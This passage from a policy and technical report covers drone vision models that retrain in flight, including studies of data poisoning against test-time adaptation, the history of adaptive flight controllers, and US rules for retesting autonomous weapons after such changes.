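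Wu and colleagues tested partial defences. One blends the batch's statistics with those stored from training, which an adversary cannot alter, and gives the stored ones 60 percent of the weight. Another uses only the stored statistics in the last few normalisation layers. Together, these cut the adversary's success rate by about half for an ordinary model, with almost no loss of accuracy, but an adversary who controlled more of the batch could still often succeed. A third defence starts from a model trained to resist deceptive images.

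Su, Li and colleagues (2024, *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*) later questioned whether such an adversary is plausible. They point out that an outsider would not know the current weights, because they change constantly, and could not see other people's images or send in all the poisoned data before normal use begins. Their adversary knows only the original model, sees only its own inputs and the model's answers to them, and supplies part of the data stream during adaptation.

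They tried seven kinds of poisoned input on CIFAR-10-C and five on ImageNet-C, which applies the same sorts of damage to ImageNet photographs. The table gives each method's error on other people's unaltered images under the kind of poisoned input that harmed that method most.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no poisoning (%) | CIFAR-10-C, worst poisoning (%) | ImageNet-C, no poisoning (%) | ImageNet-C, worst poisoning (%) |
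|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.8 | 43.8 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Tent | 19.7 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 78.0 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 26.8 | 61.3 | 72.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.3 | 63.0 | 68.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 19.1 | 53.4 | 59.9 |

Under these conditions, Wu and colleagues' approach did little damage, raising Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7 to 26.0 percent and ROID's from 16.4 to 17.8 percent. Su and colleagues designed new kinds of poisoned input that did much more damage to Tent, but CoTTA and ROID stayed far more accurate than the frozen model. The risk depends heavily on the adaptation method, and an average over methods would hide this.

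The comparison with the frozen model favours adaptation because the images are so badly damaged. On clear images like those from training, a frozen model makes few errors, so adaptation can improve it only slightly, and a model adapted on poisoned data could perform worse than the frozen one. These results from the two poisoning studies don't cover clear images.

Su and colleagues found four features that may make a method harder to poison: ignoring uncertain predictions, training on altered copies of each image, averaging the weights over time, and randomly restoring some of the original weights. Averaging may help against a burst of bad inputs, but in the long tests it only postponed the decline. A developer would need a second measure, such as resets, to deal with that decline.

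### Applying this to a drone

The most direct evidence is the tracking experiment by Xiao and colleagues, in which most adaptation methods made the tracker less accurate on drone footage. Applying the other results to a drone requires inference, because most of the experiments classified separate photographs in random order instead of locating objects, and had no aircraft to steer.

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, and a batch of 64 frames at 30 frames a second covers only about two seconds. Suppose a layer of the network produces a value of about 3 for vehicles and 1 for bare ground. In a batch with equal amounts of each, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so after normalisation vehicles score +1 and ground scores −1. If a parked column of vehicles then fills the view, with values split evenly between 2.8 and 3.2, the mean becomes 3 and the standard deviation 0.2,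 so half of the vehicles score −1, as the ground did before. Real frames usually contain plenty of background, which weakens the effect.

Experiments with sorted images give mixed support. When Sójka and colleagues grouped CIFAR-10-C images by class, accuracy fell as the grouping became stricter, though it fell less with a fixed teacher. Lim and colleagues grouped ImageNet images and saw hardly any change; ROID, for instance, went from 48.6 to 48.3 percent. The difference may be partly because CIFAR-10-C has ten classes and ImageNet has a thousand. A military detector is likely to have closer to ten.

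Collapse may also happen sooner when there are few classes. On a set with 109 classes, Lim and colleagues saw several methods lose accuracy between the first pass and the twentieth. ETA, for example, fell from 41.2 percent to 34.2, just above the frozen model's 32.5. They suggest the smaller number of classes may be the cause, since predictions can more easily concentrate on a few of them. If so, a drone that looks for five kinds of vehicle and sees only one of them all morning would be at greater risk.

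Short flights reduce the risk of collapse. A half-hour flight at 30 frames a second produces 54,000 frames, fewer than the 64,000 images between resets in RDumb. If the ground crew restores the approved model before every take-off, the drone gets a reset without extra software. The risk grows if each flight starts with the weights left by the last one. A drone's model might also decline after fewer images than in the long tests, because the photographs in those tests varied far more than 54,000 frames of one valley would.

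Unlike the adversaries in the poisoning studies, an opponent on the ground cannot set individual pixels or see the model's outputs, and distance, weather and viewing angle all alter how an object looks from the air. Their advantage is that they need no access to the drone's computer, because the camera films whatever they put in front of it. A decoy that is in view for 20 seconds of a ten-minute flight appears in only 3 percent of the frames, but those frames are consecutive. Su and colleagues found that poisoned inputs generally do more harm when they arrive one after another than when they are spread out.

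The way a program selects its training frames could raise that share. Remembrall selects the most uncertain samples, which are likely to include unusual objects. A decoy that takes up 3 percent of a flight might then supply a much larger part of the training data. Limiting how many samples come from any one object or stretch of video would reduce this, although none of these studies tested such a limit. Ignoring uncertain predictions, as Su and colleagues advise, would also help, but it conflicts with Remembrall's rule and would exclude many of the frames a drone could learn the most from.

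### The frozen model fails too

A defender of adaptation can reply that all these results compare it with a frozen model, which may be useless in the new conditions. On the medium version of the long test, the frozen model was right 17.3 percent of the time and RDumb was right 38.9 percent. On the damaged ImageNet photographs, every method that Su and colleagues tested made fewer errors under poisoning than the frozen model did without it. A commander who keeps the approved weights to avoid the risks of adaptation may therefore be relying on a model that has already failed.

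The same argument weakens the case for the fixed teacher and other safeguards that tie the model to its original weights. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses the term "blind anchoring" for the flaw of letting the original model keep its influence even where it has become unreliable. Its method loosens the tie when the original model seems to be failing. That helps if the judgement is right, but it also weakens the safeguard when labels are missing and mistakes are hardest to notice.

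However, the frozen model in most of these comparisons is a weak baseline. The long tests use an older network and severe artificial damage. In the fog experiment, which used a recent detector, adaptation added only 1.5 points. A drone's developers can also train on more varied images before approval, or retrain on the ground and test the result, so adaptation in use has to outperform those options too.

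A fair comparison would replay the same drone video, in its original order, through four versions of one recent detector: the approved model, a larger frozen model that uses the computing power adaptation would need, a version that adapts and resets, and one that adapts without resets. The video should include long empty stretches, a return to familiar terrain, and decoys placed by people who know how the system learns. The testers would score each version against human labels, repeat each run with different random seeds, and report average performance, the worst minute of every flight, and the negative flips.

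If the adapting version beat both frozen models on average and its worst minutes were no worse than theirs, there would be little reason to require fixed weights. If it were better only on average, the choice between adapting and fixed weights would depend on whether an analyst checks the detections or the drone steers by them.

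## Aircraft whose controls learned in flight: the X-15, NASA's F-15 and Neural-Fly

Vision models that retrain in flight are recent and mostly experimental, but some flight controllers have adjusted themselves in flight since the 1960s. A flight controller turns commands from a pilot or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces, the moving parts of the wings and tail that steer an aircraft. An adaptive controller also changes its own settings when the aircraft responds differently from what its designers expected. One such controller played a part in a fatal accident in 1967. NASA later placed strict limits on a learning controller in a modified F-15, and a small drone at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) learned to hold its course in strong wind.

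### The X-15's self-adjusting gain

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. It compared how fast the aircraft was rotating with how fast it should rotate, and moved the control surfaces in proportion to the difference:

correction = gain × (desired rotation rate − measured rotation rate)

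If the nose should rise at 3 degrees a second but rises at 1, the error is 2 degrees a second, and a gain of 2 adds 4 degrees of control-surface deflection. That deflection has far less effect in the thin air at the top of a flight than in the dense air lower down, so no single gain suits the whole flight.

The MH-96 found its gain by trial. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed the rule from published descriptions. The controller filtered its own output to pick out the frequencies at which instability would first appear. If the oscillation there was larger than a set threshold, it lowered the gain, and otherwise it raised it. It adapted only three numbers, one gain each for pitch, roll and yaw. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with conventional controllers, especially during re-entry. The drawback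 was that the MH-96 always worked close to the highest gain the aircraft could tolerate.

### Seventeen seconds

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 to about 81 kilometres. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of the flight. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe on the wingtip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on for a flight computer and the instruments. After Adams rocked the wings in a planned manoeuvre, the nose began to drift slowly to the right. He later switched to direct control of the small thrusters that turn the aircraft in thin air, but did not turn off the MH-96, although the procedure required it. About a minute later, he reported a spin.

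The aircraft came out of the spin upside down in a steep dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that keeps itself going. The control surfaces swung to the ends of their travel at their top speed of 26 degrees a second. When a command changes faster than a surface can move, the correction arrives late and can push the aircraft further into the next swing. The MH-96 was supposed to lower its gain when it detected oscillation, but the oscillation continued for 17 seconds, until the aircraft broke up and Adams was killed.

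Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to the loads from this oscillation, and list the MH-96's already known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. But they trace the origins of the accident to other problems. Managers had not required environmental tests of the probe because they did not consider it critical to flight. The main attitude display had two modes, and Adams's control inputs suggest that he mistook one for the other. Ground controllers kept telling him that he was in good shape while their own data were erratic. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams could very likely have recovered if the controllers had called off the mission at the first clear signs of trouble, and that switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillation.

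*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. Few crewed aircraft have flown with one, so the absence of other deaths is limited evidence that these controllers are safe.

### Would a modern controller have saved it?

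Dydek and colleagues simulated the X-15 with its MH-96 controller and modeled the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one of the two main control surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, spun and dived, and the controller's gain went into a limit cycle. They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller based on later theory, and the simulated aircraft completed the flight despite the same fault.

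One feature of the new controller matters for any system that learns from its errors. A control surface that has reached the end of its travel cannot do what the controller asks, so the aircraft misses its target even if every setting is right. The new controller calculates this part of the error and leaves it out of the learning:

error used for learning = total error − error caused by the surface reaching its limit

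This simulation does not support Dydek and colleagues' conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with the new controller. The fault they chose reproduces much of the accident, but Barshi and colleagues trace the drift to the wing-rocking manoeuvre and to what the pilot did afterwards, not to a failed surface. No controller of this kind would have corrected the pilot's reading of his display. The new controller was also designed for the same two problems that the test simulated, lost effectiveness and surfaces at their limits.

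### NASA's first generation: learning without control

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System was meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. The test aircraft was an F-15 with canards, an extra pair of small control surfaces ahead of the wings. Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* describes the two neural networks used in the first generation. Engineers trained one before flight and then froze it. It supplied the controller with 26 numbers that describe how the aircraft responds, such as how strongly the nose pitches for each extra degree of angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The other network learned corrections to those numbers in flight.

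Engineers had trained the frozen network on data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft now had round ones, and they discovered the mistake only after the 1999 flights. When the programme resumed in 2001, they left the mistake in to see whether the second network would detect it. Separate software estimated the aircraft's real responses from its motion and flagged whether each estimate was valid. The second network learned only from estimates flagged as valid.

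In the summer of 2003, the second network learned during flights, but the controller did not use its output, much as in Scaleout's shadow mode. In two 15-second test manoeuvres, the estimated correction for how pitching varies with angle of attack was 0.0025 and then 0.0024, more than half of the stored value. Another correction was 0.0017 and then 0.0030, so the estimates were not all equally dependable. When Williams put the corrections into a simulator, the predicted handling improved from the middle of three grades to the best, but the F-15 had not flown with them.

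### The second generation: a few weights that steer

In 2006, pilots flew with a different design whose output did reach the controls. An ordinary controller compared the aircraft's motion with that of a well-behaved reference aircraft. Three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to the controller's commands without estimating how the aircraft had changed. Each network multiplied a handful of signals by weights, seven in the pitch network, and added up the results.

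All of these weights changed in flight, 80 times a second. In simplified form, the rule was

change in weight = −learning rate × (error × input + damping × size of error × weight)

The first term moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. The second pulls the weight back towards zero so that it doesn't grow indefinitely. Engineers had fixed everything else beforehand, including the inputs, the learning rates and a maximum size for each weight. They also set a dead zone, a range of small errors that the rule ignores, at 120 percent of the errors seen in fairly vigorous simulated flying with no failure.

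The aircraft's software simulated two kinds of damage, which it could also remove. One changed how the canards responded to angle of attack, which made the aircraft less stable. The other froze the left stabilator, half of the movable tail, so that pulling the stick back also rolled the aircraft.

### Stopping a bad command before the aircraft responds

The ordinary controls ran on four parallel channels, so one could fail without harm, but the networks ran on one research computer with no backup. Larson, Burken and colleagues describe in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* how the team handled the worst case, in which the networks suddenly command a full deflection and hold it.

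The first monitor set limits on speed, height, angles, rotation and acceleration, and returned the aircraft to its ordinary controls if the aircraft crossed one. In a simulated nose-up failure, the monitor acted at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the monitor never acted.

The team therefore added a monitor that checks the networks' commands instead of the aircraft's motion. It keeps a window around the current command. Inside the window, the command can change at any speed, and the window slowly follows it. If the command reaches the edge, the monitor slows it down and stops the learning. If it stays there for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the monitor disconnects the networks. With the monitor, the same simulated failure peaked at about 2.3 g. This early form of runtime assurance allows the large,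 slow corrections that a damaged aircraft needs but blocks large, sudden ones.

The pilot, control room and test team provided further protection. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that engaging the networks with a failure took up to 14 switch and button presses, and the control room cleared and checked each selection. The pilot had three ways to disconnect. The team tested mild failures before worse ones and planned only manoeuvres with predicted loads within 70 percent of the design limit.

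### What NASA could show before flight

A mathematical proof guaranteed that, under its assumptions, the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded. But a bounded error can still be too large for a pilot to handle or a wing to withstand.

The engineers could test the software itself thoroughly. They ran the same inputs through the original design, the code generated from it and the flight hardware, and compared the outputs. They also inserted a sudden full command at half-second intervals throughout simulated manoeuvres, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 separate failures. If any part of the airframe exceeded 80 percent of its design load, they did not fly that condition unless further analysis cleared it. These tests showed that the monitor could contain a bad command whatever weights had produced it, so they did not depend on predicting what the networks would learn.

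Showing in advance that the learning would help was much harder. The team examined a small part of the controls' roughly 450 test configurations. The canard failure was less severe than the simulator had predicted, so the flights tested the networks less than planned. Engineers also wanted the aircraft to calculate its own structural loads in flight, but the loads model was too large for the flight computer, and Bomben and colleagues later judged that it was not accurate enough anyway.

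The designers needed a great deal of tuning in the simulator to make the system work across the flight range, which in their view contradicts the promise of coping with failures that nobody foresaw. How well a system handles the two kinds of damage it was tuned on is limited evidence of how it would handle a third.

### Better tracking, thinner margins

The networks did help with the canard failure. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports how far the strength of the pitch control loop could fall before the aircraft became unstable. The figures, converted here from decibels, come from later flights with more severe failures than those of 2006. A multiplier of 1 is the normal canard response.

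| Canard multiplier | Tolerable fall without learning (%) | Tolerable fall with learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46 | 52 |
| −1.00 | 30 | 53 |
| −1.25 | 25 | 41 |
| −1.50 | 18 | 44 |
| −1.75 | 7 | not flown |

The weights kept changing during a test, but to calculate these margins Bosworth had to treat them as constant, using their average. At a multiplier of −1.5, the pilot repeated a test in which he moved the stick back and forth faster and faster. The aircraft could not follow the fastest movements, but the resulting error still changed the weights. Afterwards the aircraft matched the reference aircraft better, but its margin against instability at high frequencies had shrunk. The learning rule contained no measure of that margin, so it would have reacted only once an oscillation began. Dydek and colleagues address the same kind of fault by leaving out errors that no setting could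 correct because the control surfaces are at their limits.

The frozen stabilator gave worse results. With the tail frozen two degrees from its normal position, one pilot found that learning slightly improved the aircraft in formation flight. The other rated its sideways handling at 7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, where anything above 3 counts as deficient, and his own corrections helped sustain a roll oscillation. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, traced this mainly to one weight that fed roll motion into the pitch controls. Increasing another weight would have offset it, but that weight barely changed. The roll errors were large enough to trouble the pilot but fell inside the dead zone, so the learning rule treated them as zero.

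A smaller dead zone would have let the network correct the oscillation, but it would also have let it learn from noise and ordinary small errors. The pilots were learning too, which made the results harder to interpret. One pilot rated the task of moving into position 6 the first time he flew with the stabilator frozen at its normal position, and 3 on a later flight with the same failure and no help from the networks.

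### Neural-Fly: frozen features and a few coefficients

Neural-Fly, a controller from Caltech, divides the learning differently. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that the air pushes on a drone in related ways in different winds. A neural network can learn the common patterns in advance, so the controller only has to find how to combine them in flight.

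They trained the network on 12 minutes of flight data from several wind speeds. During training, a second network tried to guess the wind speed from the first one's output, and the first learned to make that guess difficult. This pushed it towards patterns common to all winds. The researchers then froze it. In flight, the controller predicts the force of the wind as

predicted force = sum of (coefficient × feature)

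where the features are the frozen network's outputs. It subtracts this force in its commands and keeps adjusting the coefficients. With the matrices left out, the adaptation law is

rate of change of coefficient = learning rate × feature × (measured force − predicted force) + learning rate × feature × tracking error − forgetting rate × coefficient

The drone calculates the measured force from its acceleration, its weight and the thrust of its rotors. The tracking error combines the drone's errors in position and velocity. The last term reduces the influence of old wind conditions. Suppose there is one feature with a value of 2 and a coefficient of 0.5, so the predicted force is 1 newton, and the measured force is 1.6 newtons. With only the first term and a step of 0.1, the coefficient rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The new prediction is 1.24 newtons, and the next measurement shows whether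 the change improved the prediction.

The researchers proved that the tracking error shrinks exponentially until it reaches a bounded region. The region is larger if the frozen features describe the wind poorly, the sensors are noisy or the wind changes quickly. In a wind tunnel, the drone's typical error was about 3 centimetres in still air and 9 centimetres in a wind of 12.1 metres a second, which was stronger than any in its training data. A conventional controller that did not learn was off by more than 20 centimetres in that wind.

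### What if the model calls a bus a tank?

Updating only the last layer of a vision model closely resembles Neural-Fly's method. A developer could limit the size of that layer's weights, as NASA did with its networks, and might even prove that they converge.

But Neural-Fly's proof concerns an error that the drone measures. Gyroscope and accelerometer readings don't depend on the controller's weights, so a bad weight soon shows up as a difference between the intended and actual motion. A camera gives no such independent reading of what an object is. If a vision model misclassifies a bus as a tank, it may well do so again when the next frame shows the same bus. The aircraft's motion doesn't reveal the mistake, because a drone steering towards the bus can follow its path with a tracking error near zero.

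Training on labels from the model itself or from a teacher model does not fill this gap. Even if the updates converge as a proof predicts, they converge on those labels, including any wrong ones.

Physical measurements can check some of a vision model's other outputs. As in the nano-drone experiments, odometry can test distance estimates and a depth sensor can correct them. These checks suit a model that locates obstacles or landing pads, and they are the closest that vision has to the signal a flight controller uses.

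A second sensor can sometimes also check the class that the model assigns to an object. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the box around an object is 30 pixels high. If the model labels the object a tank and the software assumes that tanks are 2.4 metres high, the object should be 80 metres away. If a laser rangefinder measures 100 metres, the implied height is 3 metres, which fits a bus better, and the drone could exclude that label from training. The check can't distinguish between vehicles of similar height, and an inflatable decoy of the right size would pass it. A thermal camera might expose the decoy by its lack of engine heat, but a real tank parked overnight would have a cold engine too.

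## The US weapons directive: test again when learning changes the system

For weapons guided by a vision model, the United States has a written rule about changes after approval in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the rule as a duty to test a weapon again after any change to its operating state, "for example, due to machine learning". The directive itself does not mention machine learning or specify how much testing a retrained model needs.

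### What the retesting clause requires

After a weapon's initial operational test, a trial under realistic conditions, "any further changes to the system will undergo appropriate V&V and T&E" (verification and validation, and test and evaluation). This is to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers must use the best methods the department has, automate them where feasible, and look for new operating states. Each new or revised state needs its own tests. If the way the weapon moves between states has changed, the whole weapon may need another operational test.

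New weights are a change to the system in any ordinary sense, so the clause seems to cover every retrained detector. But it opens with "as directed by the DOT&E", the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees the Pentagon's operational testing. This could mean that every change needs a test and the director decides what kind, or that a change needs a test only if the director orders one. The stricter reading has some support elsewhere in the directive, where the armed services must test "any changes to the system" without that phrase, although the passage refers back to the same clause. For tests of operating states, the director clearly has discretion.

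The directive also doesn't define "critical safety features". If the term covers only features such as an abort command and a limit on where the weapon may fly, retraining the detector usually doesn't affect them. If it also covers the ability to tell a tank from a bus, almost any retraining could degrade that ability. The broader meaning fits the directive better, because its stated aim is to reduce failures that lead to unintended engagements, and it lists decoys among the causes of failure.

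The directive treats retraining as routine. It requires tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for use, they must also verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The department requires both quick changes and tests of those changes, but sets no time limit for either.

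### Who is covered, and what the Pentagon can waive

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This second category is broad enough to include an armed drone whose detector only points out possible targets to its operator.

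The directive does not cover unarmed drones. If a reconnaissance drone and an armed drone carry the same detector, the retesting clause applies only to the armed one, even if a commander orders strikes on targets the reconnaissance drone reports. The clause would therefore not apply to much of the field retraining described in earlier sections, even if an American unit did it.

Every covered weapon needs testing, but only some need senior approval. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different three must approve them before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior approval, as are weapons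 that defend bases, vehicles or drones by attacking equipment rather than people while an operator supervises.

The same aircraft can fall into either category. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although an operator makes the final decision to attack. A retrained detector would need testing in both cases, but it would need a senior review only if the unit is meant to be able to use the drone autonomously.

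The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the testing requirements, which are in a separate section. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law passed for the 2026 budget year requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. The department does not have to notify Congress when the test director decides that a small test is "appropriate", so it probably has more discretion under that word than under the waiver.

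### Do new weights make a new operating state?

The directive defines an operating state as "A variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A related term, the state transition matrix, describes the weapon's ability to move from one state to another.

One reading treats operating states as modes, such as searching, tracking and attacking, and the matrix lists which mode can follow which. Retraining the detector adds no mode, so it creates no new operating state. The other reading, which the Congressional Research Service appears to follow, counts what the weapon has learned as part of its operating state, so new weights always create a new state.

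The idea of a matrix fits modes better than weights, because nobody could write one down for every possible setting of several million weights. But the 2023 revisers did have neural networks in mind. Scharre (2023), who annotated the new text for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, linked its added requirement for transparent and auditable technology to the rise of deep learning.

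Retraining can make a weapon more dangerous without changing its list of modes. Suppose an autonomous munition switches from searching to tracking when its detector has scored an object as a tank at 0.8 or higher for ten frames in a row. In simulated passes over a bus, the old detector triggers tracking in 2 cases out of 100, and a retrained one triggers it in 30. The modes and permitted switches are the same, so the difference appears in the matrix only if it records how likely each switch is. That difference is large enough to justify testing the whole weapon again.

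New weights have to be tested however "operating state" is defined, because the clause covers "any further changes" before it mentions operating states. The definition affects only whether the weapon also needs tests tailored to a new state, and perhaps another operational trial.

### A new detector approved on the ground

A ground crew might retrain an armed drone's detector overnight to cope with snow, keeping the same classes. An operator might then compare the new model with the old one and approve it, as in Scaleout's procedure. Under the directive, that approval would not be enough. The armed service that owns the weapon is responsible for testing the change, and the test director may set the terms.

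Part of this work can be done in a day, since a benchmark of stored images takes minutes to run and the directive encourages automated tools such as simulation. A service could use the stored images to list the new model's negative flips, then simulate several thousand approaches to targets and civilian vehicles to measure how often the weapon wrongly changes mode. Engineers could repeat the tests of the abort command and the flight limits at the same time.

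Realistic trials with crews, live flights and an opponent who tries to deceive the drone would take far longer. Whether a snow update needs them depends on what "appropriate" means. A service could argue that only the detector needs new evidence, because the original trial already covered the aircraft, the crew and the controls. But that trial also showed how the aircraft flew when the old detector steered it, and stored images cannot show how it flies with the new one.

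The test director should decide in advance which tests a routine update needs. The order could specify the stored images and simulated approaches to use, the minimum results, and the kinds of change that require a new flight trial. The clause seems to allow this, since it does not require the director to consider each update separately. The ground crew could then run all the tests before the next flight, but could not lower the minimum results.

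### Normalisation layers that change in flight

Now suppose the drone recalculates the stored averages in its normalisation layers from each batch of 64 frames. At 30 frames a second, it produces a new set about every two seconds, or roughly 840 in a half-hour flight.

If each set is a further change to the system, each needs a test before the drone relies on it. A computer that handles 30 images a second could run about 60 test images in two seconds, if it stopped processing images from the drone's camera during the test. Sixty images are far too few to establish a low error rate, so on this reading the directive effectively bans the update.

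A developer could reply that the recalculation was already part of the weapon when it passed its operational test, so running it doesn't change the system. The definition of an operating state helps this argument, because the averages are a vector and reflect the conditions the drone is flying in, as its altitude does. Testers choose a range of altitudes and try an aircraft at enough points within it, rather than at every altitude.

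The comparison with altitude has a weakness, because altitude is one number, while even the nano-drone's small network has about a thousand learned scales and offsets in its normalisation layers, and so about as many stored averages. Testers can't cover every combination of averages. They could collect averages from many recorded flights, test the detector with each set, and have the drone reject any set outside the range they covered. An opponent could still look for an unusual combination inside that range.

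To be 95 percent confident of fewer than one bad set per half-hour flight, testers would also need about 2,500 independently recorded sets without a failure. Three flights would supply that many sets, but neighbouring sets from the same flight are not independent.

The developer's argument is reasonable only if the operational test included adaptation over the terrain and length of flight that the unit plans. If a contractor turns on adaptation after the test, the drone has changed under either reading and needs a new test. The separate duty to monitor for changes in "the system design or operational environment" applies in both cases.

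### A new target class

Suppose a unit encounters an unfamiliar type of radar truck and wants its autonomous munition to attack such trucks. Engineers add a class to the detector and retrain it. This update is the most likely of the three to need senior approval, because the directive lists "intended target sets" among the changes that can require a new review.

The change must be substantial enough to fall outside what the senior officials already approved. The radar truck may be included if they approved attacks on "military vehicles", but not if they approved a list of tanks. A broad approval makes later updates easier, but the officials who grant it know less about what the weapon will attack. Adding a class that helps the drone avoid something, such as ambulances, would not extend the target set, though the retrained weights would still need testing.

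Even if operating states are only modes, adding the radar truck class may create a new one, for instance if the drone attacks radar trucks from a different angle. Testing also takes longer than for the snow update, because the approval images contain no radar trucks. Someone has to collect and label independent pictures of radar trucks and of civilian trucks that look similar.

The directive sets no deadline for a senior review, and three officials could not complete two rounds of approval between a morning sighting and an afternoon flight. A waiver could remove the review, but the testing would still be required. The unit might instead have an operator select each radar truck, which keeps that use semi-autonomous. The unit could not call all radar trucks a selected group and tell the drone to attack any of them. Just Security argues that the Pentagon should clarify how narrow such a group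 must be, but the directive already rules out a general class of targets or a particular model of vehicle.

### Legal review of a weapon that changes itself

Lawyers must also review whether a weapon is consistent with the law of war. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to review new weapons. The United States has not ratified that protocol, but the directive requires its own legal review of the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of these weapons.

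Adding a new target class is clearly an intended modification. Retraining the snow detector probably is too, although lawyers might accept that an earlier review covers it if its error rates stay within agreed limits. The in-flight change is harder to classify because nobody decides on each new set of averages. Lawyers would have to review the adaptation procedure beforehand and assess how far it can shift the weapon's errors towards civilian objects. They would need the same evidence as the testers, so they couldn't review an update that happens too quickly to test.

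### The rewrite that was due in September

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest one available, and the public doesn't know whether the retesting clause has already been changed or will survive. The department must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, so some members may know more than the public.

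The memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without federal knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from sending new weights to a drone unannounced. It might also cover an adversary using decoys to corrupt what a drone learns. If so, a drone that adapts without checks would seem to conflict with the memorandum.

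Trump also gave the department 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, including methods for systems already in use. These methods could matter as much as the wording of the directive, because they might settle what an "appropriate" test is.

Some members of Congress fear that the rewrite will weaken testing. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if a revision "compresses" testing or speeds up fielding. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of the readings above the department's testers follow.

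The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting the directive's review process into law, with criteria for testing. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would make the test director's office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected against adaptive opponents. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would pass. If it did, a later defense secretary could not drop the reviews simply by rewriting the directive.

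### Project Agincourt and the demand for speed

While the rewrite was overdue, Hegseth started a programme to get drones to the forces faster. On 30 September 2026, he announced Project Agincourt, which is to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders plan for the command to begin work by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes building cheap unmanned systems "to operationalize adaptation".

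Adaptation here seems to mean mainly changing which drones the military buys and how it uses them, rather than changing a model's weights during flight. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the leaders wrote that the goal was "a system built to adapt at scale" and that the military would use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand.

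Exercises and combat can reveal faults that a laboratory misses, so speed and safety do not always conflict. But a good result in an exercise, like one in an approval test, applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Combat is also a poor first test for a weapon, because an error could lead it to attack a bus.

The testers may also change. The Senate draft includes a similar command with its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers inside that command could respond faster than a separate office and would know the drones better, but they would also work for the organisation that wants the update in use.

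A recent order on weapons that shoot down drones shows how the Pentagon might speed up repeat reviews. According to the department's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the armed services are not to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days. The order does not cover attack drones. Its rule on repeat reviews would be hard to apply to them, because a service often can't know whether a model's new weights create a new risk until it has tested them.

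### Ten projects and three "don't know" answers

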